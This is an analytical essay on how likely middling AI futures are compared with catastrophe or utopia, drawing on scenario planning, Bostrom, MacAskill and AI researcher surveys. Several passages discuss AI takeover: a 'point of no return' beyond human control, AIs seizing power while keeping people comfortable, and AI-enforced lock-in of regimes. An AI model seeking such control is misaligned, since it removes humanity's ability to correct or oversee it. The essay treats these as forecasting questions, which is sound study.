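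By 1973, Wack's team at Shell regarded the oil price rise as certain and only its timing and size as open. That amounts to a prediction, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that scenario planning at Shell "has never really been about predicting the future". Shell is therefore a poor precedent for depicting extremes that one thinks unlikely. Its example better supports telling people who expect an ordinary future that they are wrong, which worked at Shell because the planners were right.

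Shell's 1972 scenarios also had less effect than the legend suggests. No more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the presentations, and the last doubters were convinced only when the oil embargo began in October 1973. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had a far deeper impact because senior leaders were more involved in them. According to strategy+business, most companies struggle to make real decisions from the stories they imagine. A startling scenario can even backfire. Schoemaker found that when people had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, the range of outcomes they thought possible sometimes narrowed because they didn't believe their own reasons.

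Whether a scenario stretches people's thinking depends on what they already expect. Shell's managers expected steady growth, so a scenario with an oil shock stretched their thinking. A legislator who has never thought about AI taking control from humans may learn a lot from *AI 2027*. Someone who has read ten such stories could be more surprised by a detailed account of AI as an ordinary, disappointing and slightly corrupting technology. Kahn also noted that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out, and this applies to middling futures too.

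Planners in this tradition usually write sets of scenarios for this reason. The Centre for Future Generations, whose own AI scenarios draw on those of Shell and climate researchers, distinguishes Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* from such sets because it follows a single line of events. Wack thought every set should include a "surprise-free" scenario that continues present trends, so that managers would recognise their own outlook in it and not reject the whole exercise as alien, though in his experience such a scenario "rarely comes to pass".

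## The view that middling futures will not last

A middling future can last only if the world avoids catastrophe decade after decade, because extinction would end it permanently. Some people therefore accept forecasts for the next 20 or 30 years but still expect an extreme outcome eventually. If they are right, writers whose stories end in ruin or paradise may simply be looking further ahead than the forecasters.

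### Four long-run patterns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible long-run futures into four families. In the first, humanity goes extinct. In the second, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls apart and people rebuild it. In the third, technology reaches a plateau near or somewhat above today's level. In the fourth, posthumanity, technology or wealth grows so much that the human condition changes radically.

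Bostrom thinks a plateau is unlikely. He conjectures that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. He considers whether physics, technical difficulty or human choice could prevent this. The laws of physics seem to allow posthuman technology. If the work consists of many feasible steps, difficulty would only delay it, so the obstacle would have to be of another kind and block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. Humanity might decide to stop, but every country and underground group would have to keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. The surveillance or mind control needed to enforce it might also change human life so much that the result would no longer be a plateau.

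Bostrom then considers longer time scales. If each cycle of collapse and recovery has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough, the pattern will end "with probability one", unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. Plateaus also become less likely the longer the period, though Bostrom thinks they are slightly more likely to last than the cycles, because a very stable regime with much greater powers of surveillance might preserve its status quo.

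A world could be middling without a plateau in technology, however. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. A society of such people would probably count as posthuman, but it could still be middling, about as happy, quarrelsome and unequal as ours. Anyone who argues that the future will be wonderful or terrible because technology won't stand still also needs a premise about how very powerful technology affects human welfare.

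### Superintelligence as the deciding event

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander discusses the fear that AI will create a permanent underclass of people whose work nobody needs. He sees only a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. He thinks it can exist only after AI takes people's jobs and before AI either kills everyone or brings "postscarcity", an economy so productive that supporting everybody costs almost nothing.

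He thinks this interval will probably last no longer than a generation, because he expects superintelligence to arrive by then. He also expects AI to pass a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. What happens next depends on what the AIs, or the people directing them, want. In the storyline he considers most likely, this point comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s. He gives a 40% chance to a well-designed American and Chinese pause before then, and thinks a good one could delay that point by 20 to 50 years. But this hardly lowers his 20% estimate of doom, since he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps until "maybe centuries later".

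His own figures, though, leave plenty of room for superintelligence to decide humanity's future without making it extreme. He gives a 40% chance that life in 2100 will look like utopia to the people living it, including a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. If only the second kind counts as utopia, roughly 60% remains after setting aside his 20% for doom. Some of that is catastrophe in another form, such as partly misaligned AIs that permanently limit what humanity can do, and some is dictatorship. Another 20 percentage points are worlds that look like utopia to their inhabitants but not to us. In one of these, very effective bread and circuses keep people very happy, but they have lost important parts of human life. He also describes a future in which AI companies, their investors and their suppliers leave the existing economic and political system in place because they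 all profit from it.

### A middling 2045 and an extreme far future

Suppose that in every decade a middling world has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 10% chance of becoming a utopia, and that neither can be left. These numbers are invented. The world then has an 85% chance of staying middling through any one decade, and the chance that it stays middling for $n$ decades is

$$0.85^n.$$

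| Time from now | Still middling | Catastrophe | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| 100 years | 20% | 27% | 54% |
| 300 years | 1% | 33% | 66% |

A forecaster counting from 2025 would expect a middling future in 2045 and an extreme one in 2325, and these expectations are consistent. Bostrom makes a similar point with the example of a traveller. We may not know where she will be after an hour but still know that she will have arrived after five. If AI progresses faster than forecasters expect, both dates would move earlier, but the middling future would still come before the extreme one.

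How long a middling future lasts depends on how likely the world is to leave it in any given decade, and published guesses at the chance of leaving it through catastrophe differ by a factor of about ten. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, which is 0.7% per decade if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees put humanity's chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%, which is at least 6.7% per decade on the same assumption. If extinction were the only way out, a middling world would have an even chance of lasting more than 900 years at Leslie's rate, but only a century at Rees's. Bostrom suspects that scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it, so such estimates may be too high.

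Alexander estimates that during a 30-year pause in AI, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself through biological weapons, 5% through nuclear weapons and 5% through social decay, or about 5% per decade in total. He calls these numbers fake, but they illustrate how a middling world could end even if nobody built a superintelligence.

The assumption that no world leaves utopia also matters. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition. If a tenth of utopias became middling again each decade, 35% of worlds would be middling after a century instead of 20%.

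### Whether the value of the future has two peaks

According to Lovre, the standard story about superintelligence produces a probability curve with two peaks when possible futures are arranged from worthless (0%) to as good as possible (100%). Near 0% are futures in which nobody has worked out how to give AI safe aims and everyone dies, and near 100% are those in which somebody has worked it out. Futures in between are very unlikely. Lovre calls this an extremely simplified version of what an online community believes and doesn't attribute it to any particular thinker.

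Lovre rejects the two peaks partly because AI's abilities are so uneven. People might build AI mathematicians and scientists that far surpass humans at their work but not at anything else. Lovre also expects trade with AIs to be much easier than others suppose. These are decent reasons to doubt that a single AI will suddenly impose its will on everyone. They are weaker over centuries, because gradual change can still lead to one of the peaks.

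*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, deals with the very long run. It calls the two-peaked view "Dichotomy" and traces it to Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would keep improving until they were nearly ideal. The paper objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

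Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and almost any surviving civilisation gets close to it. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could therefore differ enormously in how bad they are. A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly any other, so a civilisation either finds it or achieves almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on whether this is true.

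It also raises two objections to Dichotomy in general. The first is that different groups may divide up the resources of space. If half go to people who use them superbly and half to people who waste them, the result is about half as good as it could have been. The second is that someone who isn't sure whether the curve has two peaks should average the two-peaked curve with the alternatives, and the average usually has plenty of probability in the middle.

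Readers disputed the first objection in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that if a vast number of groups divide up space, their differences will average out, and most surviving futures will be about equally valuable. The reader took this as support for Dichotomy, because the main remaining worry would be extinction before the division. But the second peak would then lie at that average, which might be far below the best, so a two-peaked forecast can still have a peak in the middle.

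### Mediocre futures, and what they are mediocre compared with

In his essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) says he thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. If it does, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one, which he defines as the future humanity would get at the 99.99th percentile of luck.

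In an essay of the series written with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that the value of a future resembles a product of many factors. They include how many people live, how people treat digital minds, whether people understand what makes a life go well, and how they share out space. To take an invented case, a civilisation that scores 70% on each of seven such factors achieves

$$0.7^7 \approx 8\%$$

of what was possible. It has done fairly well at everything and has still lost most of the value, and nobody living in it need notice.

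This is weaker support for the surveys' large middle than it appears, because MacAskill's mediocre futures include some that most people would call paradise. His example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live almost as they like on a restored Earth. He thinks even this could fall radically short of the best feasible future, though a respondent to the AI Impacts survey would surely have called it "extremely good".

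The number of peaks therefore depends on what 100% stands for. A common-sense utopia is close to the right-hand peak if 100% means a world without poverty, disease or war, but it may lie on the left, near extinction, if 100% means the best that humanity could do with billions of galaxies. Another reader of *Against Maxipok* proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy along these lines, which leaves few futures in the middle mainly because it sets a higher standard. In this version, most lasting departures from the best outcome leave less than a tenth of its value and so count as existential catastrophes.

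### How a middling world could become permanent

MacAskill's account of how a society might last doesn't depend on how good the society is. A government could give a highly capable AI the goal of upholding a constitution and put it in charge of police and military robots. The government could keep copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether its successors had drifted from that goal. The constitution could be monstrous or a dull compromise that nobody much likes. Rulers could also design new minds that approve of the regime, which would leave little need for surveillance.

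The regime doesn't have to be permanent from the start. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to gain another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He adds that inventions, which have upset many past regimes, will eventually run out. This complicates Bostrom's case, because technological development makes stasis unlikely only while there are important things left to invent.

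Fear of catastrophe could cause such a lock-in. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments consider forming a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable forever by locking in more authoritarian control. The paper presents this as a bad trade, but frightened governments might accept it.

Now add lock-in to the earlier calculation. Let $c$ be the chance per decade of catastrophe, $u$ the chance of utopia, and $\ell$ the chance that the middling world becomes permanent. In the very long run, the share of worlds that are middling is

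$$\frac{\ell}{c + u + \ell}.$$

With $c$ at 5%, $u$ at 10% and $\ell$ also at 5%, that is 25%, where before it was zero.

| Time from now | Middling, no lock-in | Middling, 5% chance of lock-in per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 72% | 73% |
| 100 years | 20% | 33% |
| 1,000 years | almost 0% | 25% |

A middling world can also last without any single moment of lock-in if it gradually becomes safer. MacAskill gives the general condition. If $h(t)$ is the rate at which worlds leave a state at time $t$, the chance of still being in it is

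$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds},$$

and this stays above zero forever only if the total area under $h$ is finite, which roughly means that $h$ has to fall faster than $1/t$. If the 15% chance of leaving the middle halves every decade, 73% of middling worlds never leave. If it falls more slowly, to 15%/2 in the second decade, 15%/3 in the third and so on, every one of them leaves eventually. Even so, 63% are still middling after a century and 32% after ten thousand years. An end that comes "with probability one" can be a very long way off.

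The likelihood of lock-in is a matter of judgement. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it at least as likely this century as extinction, counting every kind of lock-in, including wonderful and terrible ones. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is not very confident the events he describes will happen. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another essay in his series, he expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. By that estimate, most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that even an AI ruler could prevent change forever. New evidence might change how it interprets its goals, and if it sometimes acts at random, as rational agents may have reason to, it could eventually break its own lock-in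 by chance.

These disagreements hardly matter over 20 years, since a 5% chance of lock-in per decade changes the share of middling futures by only one percentage point. Over a thousand years, they determine whether a middling future is a serious possibility. Respondents who interpret "the long run" as different periods can therefore give very different answers while agreeing about how the world works. Even those with the same period in mind may disagree about whether anyone could make a middling world permanent, and how soon. If lock-in becomes possible only after a century, when four fifths of middling worlds have already ended, the same 5% chance per decade preserves just one in twenty.

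## What surveys of AI researchers give to the middle

The likelihood of a middling world depends on how far ahead one looks, but AI Impacts doesn't specify a time frame. In its five-way question, it asks AI researchers only about the effect of HLMI "in the long run", and it gives human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" effect.

AI Impacts has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,704 researchers answered this question in 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It also quotes an earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues, who put the same five outcomes to researchers in 2019 and received 524 responses. All figures are percentages:

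| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2023 mean | 2023 median | 2019 median (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| On balance good | 29 | 25 | 27 |
| More or less neutral | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| On balance bad | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Extremely bad | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The 2023 means for the three inner answers add up to 68%. (The paper's abstract contains a different 68%, the share of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.)

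### Means, medians and the other rounds

The medians add up to only 75%, so they are not a probability distribution. A median doesn't reflect how far above it the higher answers are. For example, if three respondents give "extremely good" 0%, 10% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is 23%, the same as in the survey. Scaling the 2023 medians up to 100% would give the middle 60/75, or 80%, mainly because this gives too little weight to the people who expect an extremely good outcome.

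There are too many such people to discount. Half of the respondents gave "extremely good" at most 10%, so they contributed at most 5 points to the mean of 23%. The other half contributed at least 18 points, so they gave it an average of at least 36%. By the same reasoning, the more worried half gave "extremely bad" an average of at least 13%.

The boundaries of the middle are also uncertain. If half of the 23% for "extremely good" covers progress short of utopia, the middle rises to nearly 80%. Some of the 9% for "extremely bad" may belong in the middle too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes people had in mind. But if a third of "on balance bad" is lasting dystopia, and that counts as catastrophe, the middle falls to 62%.

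AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions hardly changed between rounds, so the answers are fairly comparable. The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. If the mean for "extremely good" barely moved between 2022 and 2023, researchers gave the middle about 63% on average in 2022.

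AI Impacts collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. When asked a separate question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", they gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from 16.2% and 5% in 2023. Portfolio doesn't give the five-way split.

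The median doubled, but opinion moved much less. Writing about the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi pointed out that hardly anybody answers 7%, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered this question with at least 10%, just short of the half needed for a median of 10%. The mean rose two points, which is a better guide to the change. That gives little reason to think the middle shrank much between the two rounds, though only the five-way answers can settle that.

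### What averaging can hide

A group's average forecast can be moderate even when none of its members expects a moderate outcome. If half the group is certain of extinction, scored as 0, and the other half is certain of utopia, scored as 100, the average is 50, which looks like a forecast of a middling future.

AI Impacts avoids this by averaging the probability of each answer separately. Let $g_i$, $n_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that respondent $i$ gives to "on balance good", "neutral" and "on balance bad". Then

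$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (g_i + n_i + b_i) = \bar g + \bar n + \bar b,$$

so the sum of the three means is exactly the average probability that individuals gave to the middle. For the divided group, this comes to 0%.

The average hides how much respondents differ. It would be 68% if every respondent gave the middle 68%, and also if 68% of them were certain of a middling future and the rest were certain of an extreme one. In fact, most respondents were unsure, with 64% giving some probability to both extremes. "Some probability" can mean 1%, so the 64% includes people who barely took one of the extremes seriously. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could count how many respondents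 gave the middle more than 50%.

Polls in which each person picks a single answer are harder to use. If everybody gave 20% to catastrophe, 60% to a middling future and 20% to utopia, a poll that made them choose one would show 100% for the middling future. *Thousands of AI Authors* cites a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 20% were "extremely optimistic" about where we will end up with AI and 2% were "extremely pessimistic". The other 78% fell between the two, but that is a share of people, not the probability they would give to a middling future. It is also possible that a professor who chose "extremely optimistic" was very confident of a modestly good outcome.

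### How the choice of answers affects the total

Someone with no opinion might give each of the five answers 20%, which would put 60% in the middle three. The researchers put 68% there, only 8 points more.

People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever answers they see, a bias called partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated it in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust them too little to reflect what they believe. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers' knowledge of AI may not help them much in predicting its effects on humanity over centuries.

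The middle's 8 extra points come from respondents' doubts about an extremely bad outcome, which they gave 11 points less than an equal share. They gave "extremely good" 3 points more than an equal share and "on balance good" 9 points more, the largest gain of any outcome.

It would be a mistake to conclude that researchers really believe in the middle less than they say. Suppose that a respondent's answer is a mixture of a real belief $b$ and an even split, and that the even split has weight $w$. If $k$ of the $m$ answers on the form are middling, the reported probability of the middle is

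$$r = (1-w)\,b + w\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

With five answers, three of them middling, $k/m$ is 0.6. A reported 68% then implies

$$b = \frac{0.68 - 0.6w}{1-w},$$

which is 68% if the even split has no weight, and 76% if it has a weight of one half. The even split pulls answers towards 60%, so people who end up at 68% must have started higher. This assumes that nothing else pulls them towards the middle. thezvi suspects that something does, namely a wish to give moderate answers, and that would mean the real figure is lower.

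### The questions about extinction

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about how likely extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was. The first was about "future AI advances" causing it, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only cases caused by humans failing to control AI. The mean answers were 16.2%, 14.4% and 19.4%, respectively. Yet the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, which ought to include all of these, was 9%.

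thezvi calls these answers a direct contradiction. The medians look more consistent (5%, 5% and 10%, against 5% for "extremely bad"), and *Thousands of AI Authors* describes the results as mostly consistent. For the size of the middle, though, the means matter more.

Partition dependence could explain the difference. A question about extinction alone has two possible outcomes, it happens or it doesn't, so an even split gives it 50%. On the five-way question, an even split gives "extremely bad" only 20%. If $x$ is what respondents really believe, and the even split has the same weight $w$ on both questions, then

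$$(1-w)\,x + 0.2w = 0.09 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-w)\,x + 0.5w = 0.162.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.3w = 0.072$, so $w$ is 0.24 and $x$ is about 5.5%. With the same weight, the real figure for the middle is just over 70%. If AI Impacts had offered respondents only three answers (catastrophe, middling and utopia), they would have reported about 62% for the middle.

This calculation is rough because it treats the two questions as if they were about the same outcome, and it doesn't explain why the question about losing control had the highest mean. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so respondents should have given a lower probability on that question. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome sound more likely, or drawn attention to a danger that people had overlooked.

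Someone who trusts the separate question more than the five-way one can replace 9% with 16.2% and shrink the other four answers in proportion, which lowers the middle to about 63%. Using the 19.4% from the question about control instead lowers it to 60%.

Other critics think the answers about extinction are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its extinction question. A related worry is that people who aren't used to probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that the public's estimates of the danger from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before answering. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million and wants to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that respondents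 who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Even if the true figure for "extremely bad" were zero, the middle would gain at most 9 points, bringing it to 77%.

### Worlds without HLMI

Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. Their 68% is therefore a conditional probability, and it leaves out futures in which AI becomes very capable but people still do some tasks better or more cheaply. To include them, one has to weight worlds with and without HLMI by their chances. If HLMI has a 20% chance of never existing, and every future without it is middling, the total is

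$$0.68 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2 = 74.4\%.$$

But a world without HLMI could still be a catastrophe. Weaker AI might help someone to cause a pandemic that kills a billion people, or a war might kill that many and also end AI research. The total goes up only if worlds without HLMI are more likely to be middling than worlds with it:

| Chance that HLMI never exists | Total if all worlds without it are middling | Total if half of them are |
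|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 67% |
| 20% | 74% | 64% |
| 40% | 81% | 61% |

We can't tell from the survey which row to use. AI Impacts asked respondents when HLMI will be feasible and fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma distribution's cumulative probability approaches 100%, so the fitted curves assign "never" a probability of zero. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some of the most obvious ways for HLMI never to arrive.

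Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll that offers some evidence on the chance that HLMI is never built. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and only 3.9% thought AGI impossible. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. HLMI must outdo human workers at every task, including physical ones, so more people may think it impossible. People might also choose not to build HLMI even if they could. But unless the chance that it is never built is well above 5%, including worlds without HLMI changes the total by only a point or two.

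### Whether "neutral" makes sense

thezvi has a more basic objection, which is that 21% for a neutral outcome makes no sense. If machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, he writes, the result may be wonderful or terrible, but "what it absolutely will not be is meh". He can think of one exception, in which whoever builds HLMI uses it to stop anyone else from building one and otherwise leaves the world alone.

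This is a strong objection to a future in which little changes, but the question was about how good the effect will be, and large gains and large losses can roughly cancel out. Respondents to the same survey also didn't seem to expect stagnation. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that machines would by then be vastly better than people at every profession.

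Other answers make it less clear that respondents took HLMI seriously. On average they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. Portfolio reports that the dates in the 2024 round were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

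*Thousands of AI Authors* can't fully explain the gap. It notes that respondents who were asked about occupations had to start by considering particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and weren't told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Many people may also imagine something weaker than HLMI when they read its definition, perhaps a very good assistant. If they had the same thing in mind when they answered the five-way question, some of their 68% is a forecast about a less capable technology, which makes it weak evidence against the view that HLMI or superintelligence will push the world to an extreme.

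### Who answered

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took its survey. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had ignored it. If so, the survey probably overstates the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be true, since optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers and worried researchers more likely to answer surveys. In that case, the survey would overstate the chance of both extremes and understate the chance of outcomes in the middle.

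Judging by the response rate alone, the survey's average could be much too high or too low. But the middle would fall below half only if the 85% who didn't respond would have given it less than 47% on average, about 21 points less than those who did. Some evidence suggests that the two groups didn't differ that much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't tell that the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts paid respondents, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people left when they reached the questions about risk.

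Among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5%. It is weaker evidence about the middle, because 68% is a mean, and a small group with strong opinions can move a mean without changing a median. People who have hardly thought about the subject are also likely to rely most on an even split.

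One known bias makes the middle slightly too small. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but were only about 66% as likely to respond as the average person AI Impacts contacted. The effect is small because women made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. If, hypothetically, they gave the middle 10 points more than men did, correcting for their underrepresentation would add about a third of a point.

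People who attend an event because of its subject can answer very differently from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. That would leave at most half for the middle and utopia together. The question wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so self-selection explains only part of the difference.

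The fourth round had a response rate of 10%, lower than in 2023. According to Portfolio, it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These researchers see new systems before anyone else does. The answers were more than 18 months old by the time the results appeared.

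## What panels, tournaments and platforms give to the middle

AI researchers know how AI works, but most have no record of predicting how technology affects society. The Forecasting Research Institute also questions superforecasters, generalists who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments. It runs a new LEAP survey every month, so its answers are much more recent than AI Impacts' when published. But only a few of its questions concern how good the outcome will be, which makes the middle hard to measure. Most concern extinction, the size of AI's impact or the speed of progress.

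### What is left after extinction

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

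Subtracting these figures from 100% leaves utopia and catastrophes with survivors as well as middling futures. Such catastrophes include a war that kills half of humanity and a permanent takeover by AIs that keep people alive. If we give utopia the 23% that AI Impacts' respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome, the experts' probability of a middling future is at most 74%, before subtracting the catastrophes with survivors.

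A smaller project in April and May 2023 came closer to measuring the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. Neither group changed its forecasts much. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years.

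At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked both groups about a wider range of outcomes by 2100, worded so that they wouldn't overlap. These are the median answers, with the three kinds of extinction added together, and likewise the two kinds of very low well-being:

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| AI halves the population or worse, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
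| Powerful AI, well-being above 8 out of 10 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI, well-being below 4 | 3% | 6.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |
| Total | 91.5% | 78% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Well-being meant the average rating that people in the median country give their own lives, which in 2020–2022 was Bolivia's 5.7.

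If the top two rows count as catastrophe, the third as utopia and the next four as the middle, and each column is scaled up to 100%, the middle gets 80% from the sceptics and 32% from the worried group. Scaling medians is crude, as the AI Impacts figures showed, but the difference between the groups is far too large for that to matter.

The utopia row is the surprising one. The worried group thought a wonderful future nearly three times as likely as the sceptics did, and also thought catastrophe much likelier. Its members mostly expected AI to go either very badly or very well. The sceptics doubted both, roughly as one would expect of people who think of AI as a normal technology. A low estimate of extinction doesn't by itself leave a high probability for middling futures. The sceptics' estimates did because they also thought utopia unlikely.

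These figures come from 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so an average of the two groups would mean very little. The boundaries between outcomes are also debatable. Finland, the top country in the 2023 World Happiness Report, scored slightly below 8, and a world whose median country is slightly happier than Finland may not be a utopia. Moving part of that 38% into the middle would make the worried group look much more moderate. However, none of the outcomes was a permanent loss of human control, so a future in which AIs seized power and kept people comfortable would count as one of high or moderate well-being. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

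Worlds without powerful AI are another borderline case. If we leave them out and rescale the remaining probabilities, the sceptics' middle is 77% and the worried group's is 21%. The worried group's figure falls by more because these worlds made up a large part of its small middle.

### The next thousand years

The two groups differed less over longer periods. The institute asked about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI, consisting of extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being:

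| When a bad outcome occurs | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' forecasts give some support to the view that a middling world may not last. They thought this century would probably be safe, but they gave bad outcomes a substantial probability over the full ten centuries. Their 70% probability of no bad outcome includes utopias as well as middling worlds, so the long-run probability of a middling world must be lower.

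Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100 (medians of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics described several kinds of middling world. Some thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people after AI had mastered nearly everything else, much as self-driving cars handle most roads long before they handle all of them. Others thought robots would lag behind, so it would be hard for AI to gain power over physical resources. Some expected AI to remain a tool like the internet, or humans and machines to merge gradually. They also raised the possibility that civilisation would collapse and recover, after which people would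 either control AI or decide not to build it. Under the definition used here, a collapse that involved mass death would be a catastrophe, even if the world looked middling again a century later.

### Catastrophe and lesser harms in the 2026 panel

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how likely an AI-related catastrophe was if AI progress up to 2030 turned out slow, and how likely it was if progress turned out rapid. A catastrophe here is the institute's 10% death toll, reached within five years. The median expert answered:

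| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, that leaves about 90% for all other outcomes this century. The middle's share is at most that, because those outcomes again include utopia and a bloodless takeover by AI, as well as disasters with other causes. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any source by 2100.

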